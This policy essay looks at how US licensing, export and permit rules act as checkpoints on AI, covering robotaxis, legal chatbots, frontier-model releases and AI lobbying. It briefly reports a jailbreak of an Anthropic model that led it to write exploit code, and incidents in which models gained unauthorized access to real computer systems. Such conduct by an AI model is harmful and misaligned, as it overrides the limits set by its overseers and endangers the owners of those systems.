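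Tesla uses this category for its ride service in the San Francisco Bay Area. It holds a charter permit from the CPUC, as an ordinary chauffeur company would. The CPUC told ABC7 News (*Tesla's Bay Area Robotaxi launch*) that Tesla may not carry the public in an autonomous vehicle, even with a safety driver. But Tesla's drivers may use its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software, which is Level 2. Electrek (2026) reports that a CPUC official confirmed the service is exempt from the reporting rules for autonomous vehicles, and calls this a "regulatory blind spot." Tesla must still report some serious crashes to NHTSA.

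The distinction makes some sense, because an attentive driver can correct the software's mistakes. But people are bad at paying attention to a system that rarely needs them. The rule also has an odd effect on incentives, since companies have to disclose less about software that isn't good enough to drive alone than about software that is good enough.

Regulators have tried to close the gap in two ways. In December 2025, the DMV found that Tesla had advertised its driver assistance deceptively, then dropped a threatened suspension after Tesla stopped using the name "Autopilot" in its California marketing. The CPUC's current rulemaking also covers driver assistance (CPUC, 2025).

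### Who may give legal advice?

Every American state bars people without a law license from practicing law for others. Definitions of legal practice vary and are often vague, but most states distinguish general information from advice about a particular person's situation. A website can explain how eviction works, but telling a tenant which defense to raise may count as practicing law. The ban applies to whoever gives the advice. People may always represent themselves, so a tenant who uses a chatbot's advice in court breaks no rule.

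State bars, attorneys general and courts enforce the ban on practicing law without a license, usually after a complaint. Violators can face court orders and fines, and in many states criminal charges. But no state examines a legal chatbot before its launch as the DMV examines a driverless car. An AI company can't apply for a law license, so regulators have no application to refuse. Legal advice is also private. An official can see a car in a construction zone, but usually hears about bad legal advice only if the client recognizes it and complains.

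Rules against practicing law without a license have blocked software before. In January 1999 a federal judge in Texas ruled that selling Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that helped people write wills and contracts, amounted to practicing law without a license, and banned its sale. Within months the Texas legislature exempted software that clearly states that it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice, and an appeals court then lifted the ban.

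### DoNotPay and ChatGPT

DoNotPay, which began by helping people contest parking tickets, advertised itself as "the world's first robot lawyer." In January 2023 its founder, Joshua Browder, planned to have its AI coach a defendant through an earpiece in traffic court. He dropped the plan after, by his account, state bar officials warned that he could go to jail. In this rare case, the ban on unauthorized practice of law stopped a use of AI before it happened, but only because Browder had announced the plan publicly.

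The main federal action against DoNotPay came under a different law. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, said the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer and had employed no lawyers to check its output. Its final order, in early 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify past subscribers. The order did not forbid the company to give legal help, but it barred it from claiming without evidence that its service performs like a real lawyer. A company that makes no such claim could sell an equally untested chatbot without breaking that rule.

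Private plaintiffs have also had trouble getting courts to judge the quality of the advice. MillerKing, an Illinois law firm, sued DoNotPay for practicing law without a license, but a federal judge dismissed the case in November 2023 because the firm had not shown that DoNotPay had harmed it.

A newer suit alleges concrete harm. In March 2026 Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago. According to the complaint, a woman who had settled a disability claim against Nippon consulted ChatGPT, dismissed her lawyer and used the chatbot to write many meritless filings. Nippon accuses OpenAI of practicing law without a license and wants it to pay the insurer's costs and $10 million in punitive damages. Nippon is an odd plaintiff to enforce a rule meant to protect clients, because it was the opponent of the person who got the advice. Whatever its result, the suit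 came only after Nippon had paid to answer the filings.

OpenAI's usage policies bar people from using its products to give tailored legal advice without a licensed professional's involvement. When the company reworded the policies in October 2025, it said ChatGPT's behavior had not changed. As with Quicken Family Lawyer's disclaimer, the wording may affect who is liable without changing what the software tells people.

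### Experiments with the ban

Utah's Supreme Court opened a sandbox for legal services in 2020, six years before the state's experiment with AI prescriptions. Approved companies may offer help that would otherwise count as unauthorized practice of law, including help from software, and must report data on their services and any complaints. Reported harm has been rare, though clients who lose a case because of bad advice may never find out why. Arizona has allowed people who are not lawyers to own law firms since 2021. This makes it easier for technology companies to invest in legal services, but licensed people must still do the legal work.

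The ban remains in force elsewhere. In 2022, California's legislature stopped the State Bar from spending money on a similar sandbox. In New York, the nonprofit Upsolve wants to train volunteers to advise people sued by debt collectors, and argues that the ban violates freedom of speech. A federal judge agreed in 2022, but an appeals court overturned the ruling in September 2025 and told the judge to apply a more lenient test to the ban.

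### Clients or lawyers?

The case for the ban is that clients can't judge legal advice until it is too late. Someone who misses a filing deadline may lose a home or a right to appeal. A license also gives courts a person to hold responsible, since they can't discipline a chatbot. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a judge fined two New York lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting cases that ChatGPT had made up.

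The case against the ban is that most people who need a lawyer don't get one. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans received no help or not enough for 92% of their serious civil legal problems. Without a chatbot, they would often get no help at all. Lawyers also benefit from the ban because it limits competition, and they dominate the bodies that define and enforce it. Deborah Rhode's 1981 study, *Policing the Professional Monopoly*, found that only about 2% of unauthorized-practice inquiries and complaints both came from customers and involved a specific injury. That figure is old, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the ban exists mainly to protect clients.

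Research on other licensed occupations mostly supports the critics. Kleiner and Soltas (2023), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, found that licensing raises wages, reduces employment and destroys about 12% of the value an occupation creates for workers and consumers. Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2024), in *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, studied people hiring home-repair workers through a website. Where licensing was stricter, prices were higher but customers were no more satisfied.

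This is hard to apply to lawyers for two reasons. Kleiner and Soltas compared occupations that some states license and others don't, but every state licenses lawyers. Clients also can't judge a contract nearly as well as homeowners can judge a paint job, so their satisfaction is a poor measure of legal quality. There is also counterevidence, since fewer mothers died in American states that began licensing midwives in the early twentieth century.

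The most direct evidence on lawyers comes from *What Is the Objective of Professional Licensing?* (Pagliero 2011), which compared bar exams and starting salaries across states and found that exam difficulty fits the goal of raising lawyers' pay better than the goal of serving the public. The ban can protect both some clients and lawyers' incomes, but the evidence that it protects incomes is stronger. It can have either effect without anyone testing whether a particular chatbot gives good advice.

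### The two checks compared

| Condition | California's driverless-car permits | The ban on unauthorized practice |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Driverless cars, but not supervised driver assistance | Unclear for software |
| Timing | Before each stage, and during operation | Usually after a complaint |
| Scrutiny | Safety case, crashes, system failures | Whatever one dispute brings to light |
| Power to refuse | Strong, including partial limits | Court orders and fines, but no application to refuse |
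| Difficulty of avoidance | High for a driverless car, low if a driver stays in it | Low |

Some of the difference comes from the technology. A robotaxi has a location and a license plate, and bystanders film its mistakes, whereas a chatbot can give a million people bad advice about their leases without anyone noticing a pattern. A state that wanted to oversee legal chatbots would therefore need something like the DMV's data reports even more than the DMV does. For example, it could require that the chatbots be tested on realistic cases and the error rates published.

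The rest of the difference comes from design. The DMV can oversee driving software because California's legislature told it to, and because the agency rewrote its rules after years of experience with Cruise, Waymo and others. Its permits meet the five conditions much better than NHTSA's brake-pedal exemption or a zoning hearing does, but they are the least accidental of these checks. The ban on unauthorized practice of law is still almost entirely accidental as a check on AI. It is much more effective at discouraging companies from calling a product a lawyer than at stopping the product from giving legal advice.

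## Which advanced AI systems pass no such checkpoint?

In the United States, a company needs permission to run a driverless taxi or to sell software that reads X-rays. Until June 2026, it needed no permission to train a frontier model, use it in its own offices and sell access to the public. That month the Commerce Department required a license for two models, and it lifted the requirement 18 days later.

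### From training to updates

Nobody needs a permit to train a frontier model. Once a data center has its building and power permits, its owner can train any model there. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs to the government, without requiring them to get approval, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Federal controls on AI chips mainly restrict foreign buyers and users. In November 2026, for example, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) issued a rule to stop people from evading those controls by remotely using American chips in a third country's data centers.

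A company's staff can use a new model before any customer does, and this also requires no permit. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how the internal version can be riskier than the public one. Employees often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. The company may also let the model edit its code, start training runs or direct other AI systems. No customers or outside researchers are there to notice if something goes wrong.

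California and New York have passed laws that require reports on internal use. Under California's SB 53, large developers must send a summary of the risks every quarter and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours. Neither act lets an official refuse permission. Kwon and Casper find that both acts leave key terms undefined, such as using a model "extensively," and don't specify which changes to a model require a new disclosure between reports. Officials receive a summary without the test data behind it and cannot check it independently.

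The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from 2025, would go further by letting the government ask a developer for its code, training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). But Kwon and Casper find that enforcement applies only to deployment, which the bill defines as giving access to people outside the company. A company could refuse to cooperate without penalty if it kept its model in-house. The government would also have to know which company to ask. Oversight starts earlier in other dangerous fields. Federal inspectors work inside nuclear plants, and drug companies submit their trial plans to the FDA before and during testing.

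Public release needs no approval either. Anthropic released its Fable 5 model on June 9, 2026, a week after President Trump set up voluntary pre-release testing in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). According to Anthropic, the U.S. government and Britain's AI Security Institute helped test the model's safeguards in the weeks before launch. But neither was responsible for approving the release. Three days after the release, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the model as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people."

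The checkpoints in earlier sections apply to a general-purpose model only when somebody turns it into a regulated product, such as a device that diagnoses skin cancer. The maker of a general chatbot can also replace the underlying model overnight without permission, whereas an AI medical device would need a new review or a change plan.

### Friction in the wrong place

Mowshowitz wants little friction for most uses of AI, but he would put the development of models that might kill everyone at step 2 of his scale of friction. He wants the option of moving it to step 3 or 4 "on a dime," and he wants the data for that decision gathered in advance. American rules come close to reversing this. In Utah, doctors check every blood pressure prescription that an AI renews, while a laboratory needs no similar check to let an AI rewrite the software that trains its successor.

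He also warns against rules that burden orderly, visible activities and so make disorderly, hidden ones relatively easier. A medical AI product with a named manufacturer and a trial record is among the most visible AI systems, while a research model that only employees can use is among the least.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, gave a bleaker version of the argument in a 2021 exchange with the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano expected the economy to speed up visibly before AI became overwhelmingly powerful. He forecast that world output would double within four years before it first doubled within one. Yudkowsky expected output to stay on trend until the world ended abruptly, partly because he thought regulation limits how fast better technology can raise output in fields such as housing and medicine, while no regulator slows AI research.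 He cited COVID, when the FDA kept to its usual pace even though people were frightened.

If Yudkowsky is right, accidental checkpoints miss the dangerous systems and, worse, hold back the economic changes that might have warned people about what was coming.

In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, rejected the idea that regulation "strangles all big GDP boosts." He had gone through the American economy industry by industry and saw room for AI to spread on a large scale.

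Events since then support Yudkowsky's view of the laboratories. Kwon and Casper cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that AI was generating about 90% of the company's code. They also cite OpenAI's goal of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026. Neither company needed a permit for this work, whereas Waymo waited more than six months for approval of its latest expansion in California.

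But Shulman seems to have been right that regulation wouldn't hold AI back everywhere. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users by October 2025, less than three years after its launch. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, reached $1 billion in annualized revenue within six months of its general release in May 2025. Few programmers need a license, so Claude Code faced nothing like the ban on practicing law without one.

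The contrast between coding and medicine suggests that friction has changed where AI spreads first more than whether it spreads. If so, it may have perversely steered investors toward coding tools, which speed up AI research, because coding is easier to enter than medicine. This effect is probably small, because AI companies had good commercial reasons to start with software anyway.

### Does slow adoption limit the harm?

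Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take a much more favorable view of slow adoption in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that a capable model in a laboratory has little power until people give it something important to do. People do this slowly when mistakes would have serious consequences, because they want to see the system succeed at less important tasks first. Regulators such as the FDA add their own requirements. One of the paper's examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when researchers checked it in a hospital. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, as electricity did, which would leave time to find such failures.

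The number of people who use chatbots is a poor measure of how far AI has been adopted. About 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Asking a chatbot for a recipe is also a much weaker form of adoption than a hospital letting AI choose treatments.

Medicine mostly supports that view, as Utah's cautious refill program shows. But a hospital's caution doesn't protect a patient who asks a free chatbot instead.

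Slow adoption also does little against deliberate attacks. A criminal can use AI to break into a hospital's computers whether or not the hospital has adopted it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people will misuse AI, but they would rather strengthen defenses against particular attacks than restrict the models, partly because defenders need the models too.

Their argument looks weakest for AI used inside the company that built it. In medicine, the developer has to convince a hospital, an insurer and often a regulator. An AI company using its own model decides for itself whether to trust it, and it gains from using the model early. Competition gives it another reason to hurry. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. The incidents show that a model can do unauthorized things before any regulator has approved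 it for anything important, though they don't show that a catastrophe is likely.

Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about hospitals, and Yudkowsky is right that nothing similar slows the AI laboratories. That doesn't mean regulators should remove the delays in medicine. Faster FDA review might help patients, but it wouldn't add any scrutiny of the laboratories' internal models.

### Eighteen days in June

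Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 together as versions of the same model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards against misuse, especially for hacking, and was open to the public. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners who use it to find and fix weaknesses in software.

On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report based on a copy of the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to obtain a license before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. He threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

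Lutnick's order took effect at once and covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), an Associated Press report, called the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to the most advanced AI.

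| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models |
| June 12 | Lutnick requires a license; Anthropic disables both models |
| June 23 | Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sues the government |
| June 26 | Lutnick exempts certain trusted partners of Mythos 5 and Anthropic's foreign employees |
| June 30 | Lutnick lifts the requirement for both models |
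| July 1 | Anthropic restores access |

The June 30 letter ended the license requirement for both models, though S&P Global (2026) describes the outcome as a partial reversal. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Lutnick as writing that a license was "no longer required." He attached conditions, and according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls.

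### A cyber weapon or a routine bug hunt?

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. They had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak) and used it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

The two sides disagree about how serious this was. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and acted only when it refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Sacks said the jailbreak had enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon." An administration official accused the company of "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

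Anthropic replied that the finding was minor. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that three less capable models, including one from another American company and one from China, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read the Amazon report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

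Anthropic is an interested party, but it named the models it tested, and anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison. The government has not published an evaluation of its own. If Anthropic is right, the shutdown did very little to hinder attackers, who could use another model, but it stopped partners from using Mythos 5 for defense.

During the delay, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, thought both were extremely strong. It is unclear whether the training or testing required shutting the models off for everyone.

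### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick relied on two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it tell a company, in an "is-informed" letter, that a particular export needs a license because foreign military intelligence might use it. These letters take effect without public notice or comment, and Just Security notes that Commerce has sent them fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the June order the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

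The main legal difficulty is that the model stayed on Anthropic's servers, even when a user in Paris typed a question and got an answer. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treated remote use of software as not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would be unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

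Under the export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that this requires a "release" of the technology, and a user never sees the model's weights or source code. The essay also notes that the military-intelligence rule covers a defined set of countries, such as China and Russia, while Lutnick restricted every foreign national.

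Commerce can argue that access can give away some of the technology, because a foreign laboratory can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. Rozenshtein adds that export law defines technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. An answer that helps somebody build a cyber weapon might qualify as technology. That theory would justify blocking dangerous answers, but it supports a ban on all foreign access only if the company's filters don't work.

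No court settled the question. Legion dropped its suit once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. A future challenger would face a statute that exempts export-control decisions from much of the judicial review that agencies ordinarily face.

### Export law against the five conditions

Export law was an improvised checkpoint in June rather than an accidental one. Congress wrote it to control what leaves the country, and Lutnick chose to use it because he wanted to stop two particular models. NHTSA's brake rule, by contrast, applied to Zoox without anyone deciding that its software needed attention.

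The letter carried more power to refuse than any other check considered so far. With it, one official shut down a product worldwide within hours and then obtained promises about future models. The letter came before any known harm, but three days after release and after weeks of government testing. A regulator with a regular process would have raised its objection during the testing.

Scrutiny is harder to judge. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on an evaluation of the model's risks, and named CAISI as the office that makes such assessments. S&P Global reports that he also confirmed that no other department had conducted a review, and said none was required. The government had competent people, but it has not shown what they concluded before the letter went out.

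The order's reach was narrow and looked arbitrary. According to the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether other models had the same capability and whether Commerce had held them to the same standard. Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to restrict comparable models. He also notes that Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over a separate blacklisting, so some saw the letter as punishment. That view is hard to disprove without a published standard.

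In *The Captured Exception*, the Substack writer harmoniousdiscourse draws on John Locke for a reasonable defense of acting this way in an emergency. Locke thought a ruler might pull down a house to stop a fire without waiting for a law. But the essay also cites his warning that good uses of such power become precedents for bad ones.

No rule requires a company to apply for the government's permission to release a frontier model. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concluded that companies now need it, which is too strong as a statement of law but closer to the truth in practice. Two weeks after the letter, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, without an order. Kessler told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't cooperate voluntarily.

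Those tools apply only when a foreigner gets access. A company that kept its most capable model in-house and let only American citizens and permanent residents use it would need no export license, even on the broadest reading of the June letter.

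## Can AI-assisted lobbying weaken the rules behind these checkpoints?

Every checkpoint described so far rests on a statute, regulation or local ordinance that can be amended or repealed. AI companies lobby for changes that suit them, and OpenAI raised its federal lobbying spending from $260,000 in 2023 to about $1.8 million in 2024. Companies in any industry can lobby this way, regardless of what AI can do. AI's abilities matter when lobbyists for any industry use it in their work, and when officials use it to choose which rules to repeal.

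### What gets cheaper

A lobbyist has to find the bills that affect a client, judge which ones could pass, draft amendments, and persuade legislators that voters care.

In *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* (2023), Nay tested the first of these tasks. He gave OpenAI's text-davinci-003 a summary of a bill in Congress and a description of a public company, and asked whether the bill was relevant to the company. If the model answered yes, it drafted a letter asking the bill's sponsor for changes. Its relevance judgments were correct about 75% of the time. Always answering "irrelevant" would have been correct about 71% of the time, and an OpenAI model from earlier in 2022 was correct 52% of the time. Nay did not test whether the letters would persuade anybody. Both models are several generations old, and current ones would probably sort bills much better.

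Predicting whether bills will pass has the same baseline problem. Of nearly 70,000 bills introduced in Congress between 2001 and 2015, only 2,513 became law, so always predicting failure would have been right 96% of the time. Party membership also predicts most votes. The valuable forecasts are about a few undecided members, and a lobbyist who can call their staff may know things that a model can't find in public records.

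Organized groups could easily draft bills even before AI. A 2019 investigation by USA Today and its partners found that over eight years, state legislators had introduced more than 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from model laws. The Cicero Institute's template for licensing medical AI is a recent example. AI can fit such a template to each state's statutes and reword it so that a search for copied text no longer reveals the common source. It can also help legislators without a large staff. In 2023 a councilman in Porto Alegre, Brazil, had ChatGPT write an ordinance on stolen water meters, and told his colleagues only after they had passed it unanimously.

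AI may affect lobbying most through comments and letters, because it can write thousands that don't look alike. In 2019 Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, used an early language model to submit about 1,000 comments on an Idaho Medicaid proposal. They made up more than half of all the comments, and people who tried to tell them from human ones did no better than chance. In a 2020 experiment, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 state legislators. Students wrote some of the emails and GPT-3 wrote the rest. The reply rate for GPT-3's emails was less than two percentage points below the rate for the students', though a reply doesn't show that an email would change a legislator's vote.

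*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) measured persuasion directly by having nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with 19 AI models. Using many facts and pieces of evidence changed more minds than tailoring the conversation to the person, though the most persuasive models also made more false claims. If officials respond the same way, one well-researched comment could influence them more than a thousand personalized ones, but the experiment did not test regulators.

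### Twenty thousand emails about gas heaters

The best-documented American case involves furnaces and water heaters. The regulator, the South Coast Air Quality Management District, covers about 17 million people around Los Angeles and is the kind of local agency that issues air permits for data centers' generators. In June 2025 its board considered rules that would set sales targets for zero-emission heaters and charge manufacturers a fee on gas ones. The agency's staff expected the rules to prevent about 2,500 premature deaths. The board rejected them 7–5, then voted 7–4 to look at weaker options, according to Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances*.

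Before the vote, the agency received more than 20,000 emails against the rules through CiviClick, which calls itself an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform." Most items on the board's agenda draw a handful of comments. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that consultant Matt Klink ran the campaign. He is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas. Klink did not answer questions about who paid for the campaign.

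Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* describes why the agency's staff became suspicious. One email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule his own staff had written, and several messages under different people's names came from the same CiviClick address. Staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders, and only five replied. Two confirmed that they had sent their letters, and three knew nothing about them.

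Three out of five is too small a sample to show how many of the 20,000 emails were unauthorized. Even if those five people were chosen at random, the result would be consistent with a share anywhere from about 15% to 95%, or roughly 3,000 to 19,000 emails. And the sample was probably not random, since people whose names had been misused may have been more likely to answer. CiviClick says it contacted more than half a million people. If so, it needed only about 4% of them to agree, and that many real people might well have done so.

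Nobody has shown that AI wrote the campaign's emails. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, says the company did not use its AI tools in this campaign, but the Sierra Club's Dylan Plummer doesn't believe him. In March 2026, state lawmakers asked California's attorney general to investigate (CleanTechnica, *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign*, 2026).

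Other accounts have overstated this evidence. A coalition of California's local governments told the legislature that "many" people had disowned their emails, when three had. After a similar campaign in the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people said they had never sent the comments submitted under their names. A Los Angeles Times column said that campaign had used AI, and Star-Telegram's *Los Angeles Times commentary correction* records the retraction. The group behind the campaign had hired a company that advertises AI, but the group says it did not use any.

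People can forge public comments on a large scale without a language model. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on the 2017 repeal of federal net neutrality rules were fake.

### Did the emails change the vote?

People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. Klink said in a sponsored article that CiviClick had "made the ultimate difference," but both he and the company benefit if future clients believe it.

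Two switched votes would have reversed the result, and two members could plausibly have voted no for several other reasons. LAist's *As SoCal air regulators try to phase out polluting appliances* describes months of conventional lobbying, in which the gas company and a business coalition sent local officials pre-written letters and resolutions. Almost 40 local governments publicly opposed the rules. Ten of the board's 13 members hold elected office, so this opposition probably mattered to them. The local U.S. Attorney had also threatened to sue if the rules passed.

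Board members who voted no mostly talked about cost. One said that some of his constituents were "ready to run him out of town," according to Legal Planet's *Why Did SoCal Air Regulators Reject Clean Air Rules?* (2025). The emails may have contributed to that impression. The Orange County Board of Supervisors' press release *The People finally win with latest AQMD ruling* (2025) credits the outcome to more than 250 people who spoke out.

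The emails may have helped, but the vote is easy to explain without them. There is better evidence that they delayed it, since LAist reports that the lobbying and the thousands of comments together put off the vote by more than four months.

### Choosing rules to repeal

Officials can also use AI to look for rules to remove. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's cost-cutting office, planned to run about 200,000 federal regulations through an AI tool and list half of them for deletion (Thubron, *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*, summarizing a Washington Post report). The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) had already used the tool to make decisions on 1,083 sections of its rules in under two weeks. The White House said that no plan had been approved.

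HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), a set of internal documents, describes how the process was supposed to work. A language model checks each section of a regulation against the statute behind it to determine whether the statute requires that section. It then recommends deleting all, part or none of the section, using nine criteria. These include legal tests, such as whether a rule goes beyond the best reading of the statute, and policy judgments, such as whether a rule harms national interests by impeding innovation. HUD staff review each recommendation, and lawyers edit the results. The software also drafts the proposed rule, sorts the public's comments and drafts the final rule.

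Staff could overrule the tool, but the instructions made deletion "the default case." An employee who agreed with a deletion had nothing more to write. Employees had to write three or four sentences to explain keeping a section against the tool's advice, but only about one to explain deleting a section against its advice. This is a small example of the uneven friction that Mowshowitz warns about.

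The documents include a promise of 93% time savings. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* quotes a former Labor Department employee who called the assumptions about reviewing comments "wildly incorrect" because the work often took weeks. A HUD employee said the tool's output claimed that the drafters of some rules had misunderstood the law, when the tool had misread it.

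Other agencies have similar projects. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) mentions a Treasury tool that identifies regulations for repeal and drafts the documents. *Using AI for Governance and Personnel Decisions*, by Democracy Forward, an advocacy group that opposes the administration, says the Department of Veterans Affairs has used AI to repeal guidance documents. Leaders at the Department of Transportation, which includes NHTSA, planned to use Google's Gemini to draft new rules. The department's general counsel said "We want good enough," according to ProPublica.

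It is much harder to find regulations that were repealed because of these tools. FedScoop's sources could not tell whether HUD had repealed anything based on SweetREX's output. A Bloomberg Law review, summarized in Bloustein School's *Trump’s Actions to Slash Red Tape Fall Short of Early Promises* (2026), found that the administration had eliminated only a handful of major rules in more than a year. The White House claimed 129 deregulatory actions for every new regulation, but an analysis cited by Government Executive (2026) concluded that officials "gamed" the count. Some of the claimed savings came from formally repealing chemical security standards whose legal authority had lapsed in 2023, according to George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center's *Behind the $211.8 Billion*.

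Drafting was probably never the main obstacle to repealing a regulation. An agency usually has to publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons that will survive in court. In 1983 the Supreme Court overturned NHTSA's repeal of a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts because the agency had not adequately explained its decision. Just Security's *Trump Administration's Deregulatory Playbook* reports that some agencies have also resisted, sometimes declining to repeal rules indiscriminately or to skip public comment.

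Still, this kind of review particularly threatens accidental checkpoints. SweetREX compares a rule with the statute that authorized it, and that statute won't mention an accidental checkpoint's value as a check on AI. A reviewer who read the brake-pedal standard would see an outdated hardware rule, with nothing in the text to show that it had allowed NHTSA to demand monthly reports on Zoox's driving software. Human reviewers could miss this too, especially when reviewing 100 sections a day.

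### AI for objectors

The same tools can make rules harder to remove and projects harder to approve. In Britain, a service called Objector scans a planning application, ranks the possible grounds for objection, and writes letters and speeches for the planning committee. A couple in Kent designed it after spending, by their estimate, hundreds of hours opposing a plan near their home. *SB 1159* (2026), from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes a Guardian report in which experts warn that such services could bring the planning system to a halt. An American data center would be an obvious target, since zoning fights already depend on long documents about noise, water and power.

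AI could also slow the repeal of federal rules. The HUD instructions suggest making routine deletions by "direct final rule," which lets an agency skip the usual proposal stage. But agencies normally withdraw such a rule if they receive one significant objection. A small advocacy group could use AI to read every deletion and write a serious objection to each one it wanted to stop.

People without lawyers can now use AI to produce court filings that once required a lawyer. NBC News reported in 2025 on Lynn White, a tenant in Long Beach, California, who used ChatGPT and another AI tool to help overturn an eviction. AI can also help people produce meritless filings, as Nippon alleges in its suit against OpenAI. A judge cannot easily accept filings like White's and keep out meritless ones, because somebody has to read them first.

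AI makes writing easier, which helps people who had a good case but no means of presenting it. The California committee notes that AI may especially help people with disabilities take part.

### If both sides have the same tools

Suppose a rule would cost one company $1 million and save 100,000 residents $20 each. If a competent comment takes $500 of professional time, only the company will pay for one. If AI cuts the cost to $1, many residents may comment, while the company saves only $499. Cheaper comments therefore help scattered people with small stakes more than they help an organized opponent, at least while officials still pay attention to each comment.

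That advantage may not last. Once officials know that 20,000 letters cost almost nothing to produce, they have reason to discount them and rely more on things that are still expensive, such as original studies, expert testimony, campaign donations and credible threats to sue. Companies usually have more of these. It also matters more whether officials trust the sender. A single letter from more than 130 known organizations opposing the Protect American AI Act probably impressed the House committee more than thousands of emails from strangers would have.

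If AI lets both sides produce unlimited objections, delay helps whoever prefers the status quo. That means neighbors when a developer proposes a data center, industry when an agency proposes a new safety rule, and a rule's defenders when an agency proposes to repeal it. AI could thus protect existing checkpoints from repeal while making it harder for agencies to create deliberate oversight of AI.

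This protection works only where the law gives objectors a formal role. Congress can rewrite a statute regardless of what commenters say, as it did with the 2026 permitting act. Decision-making power also matters inside an agency. At HUD, the people who made deletion the default had more influence over the process than an outsider would have gained from a better language model.

### Disclosure and identity checks

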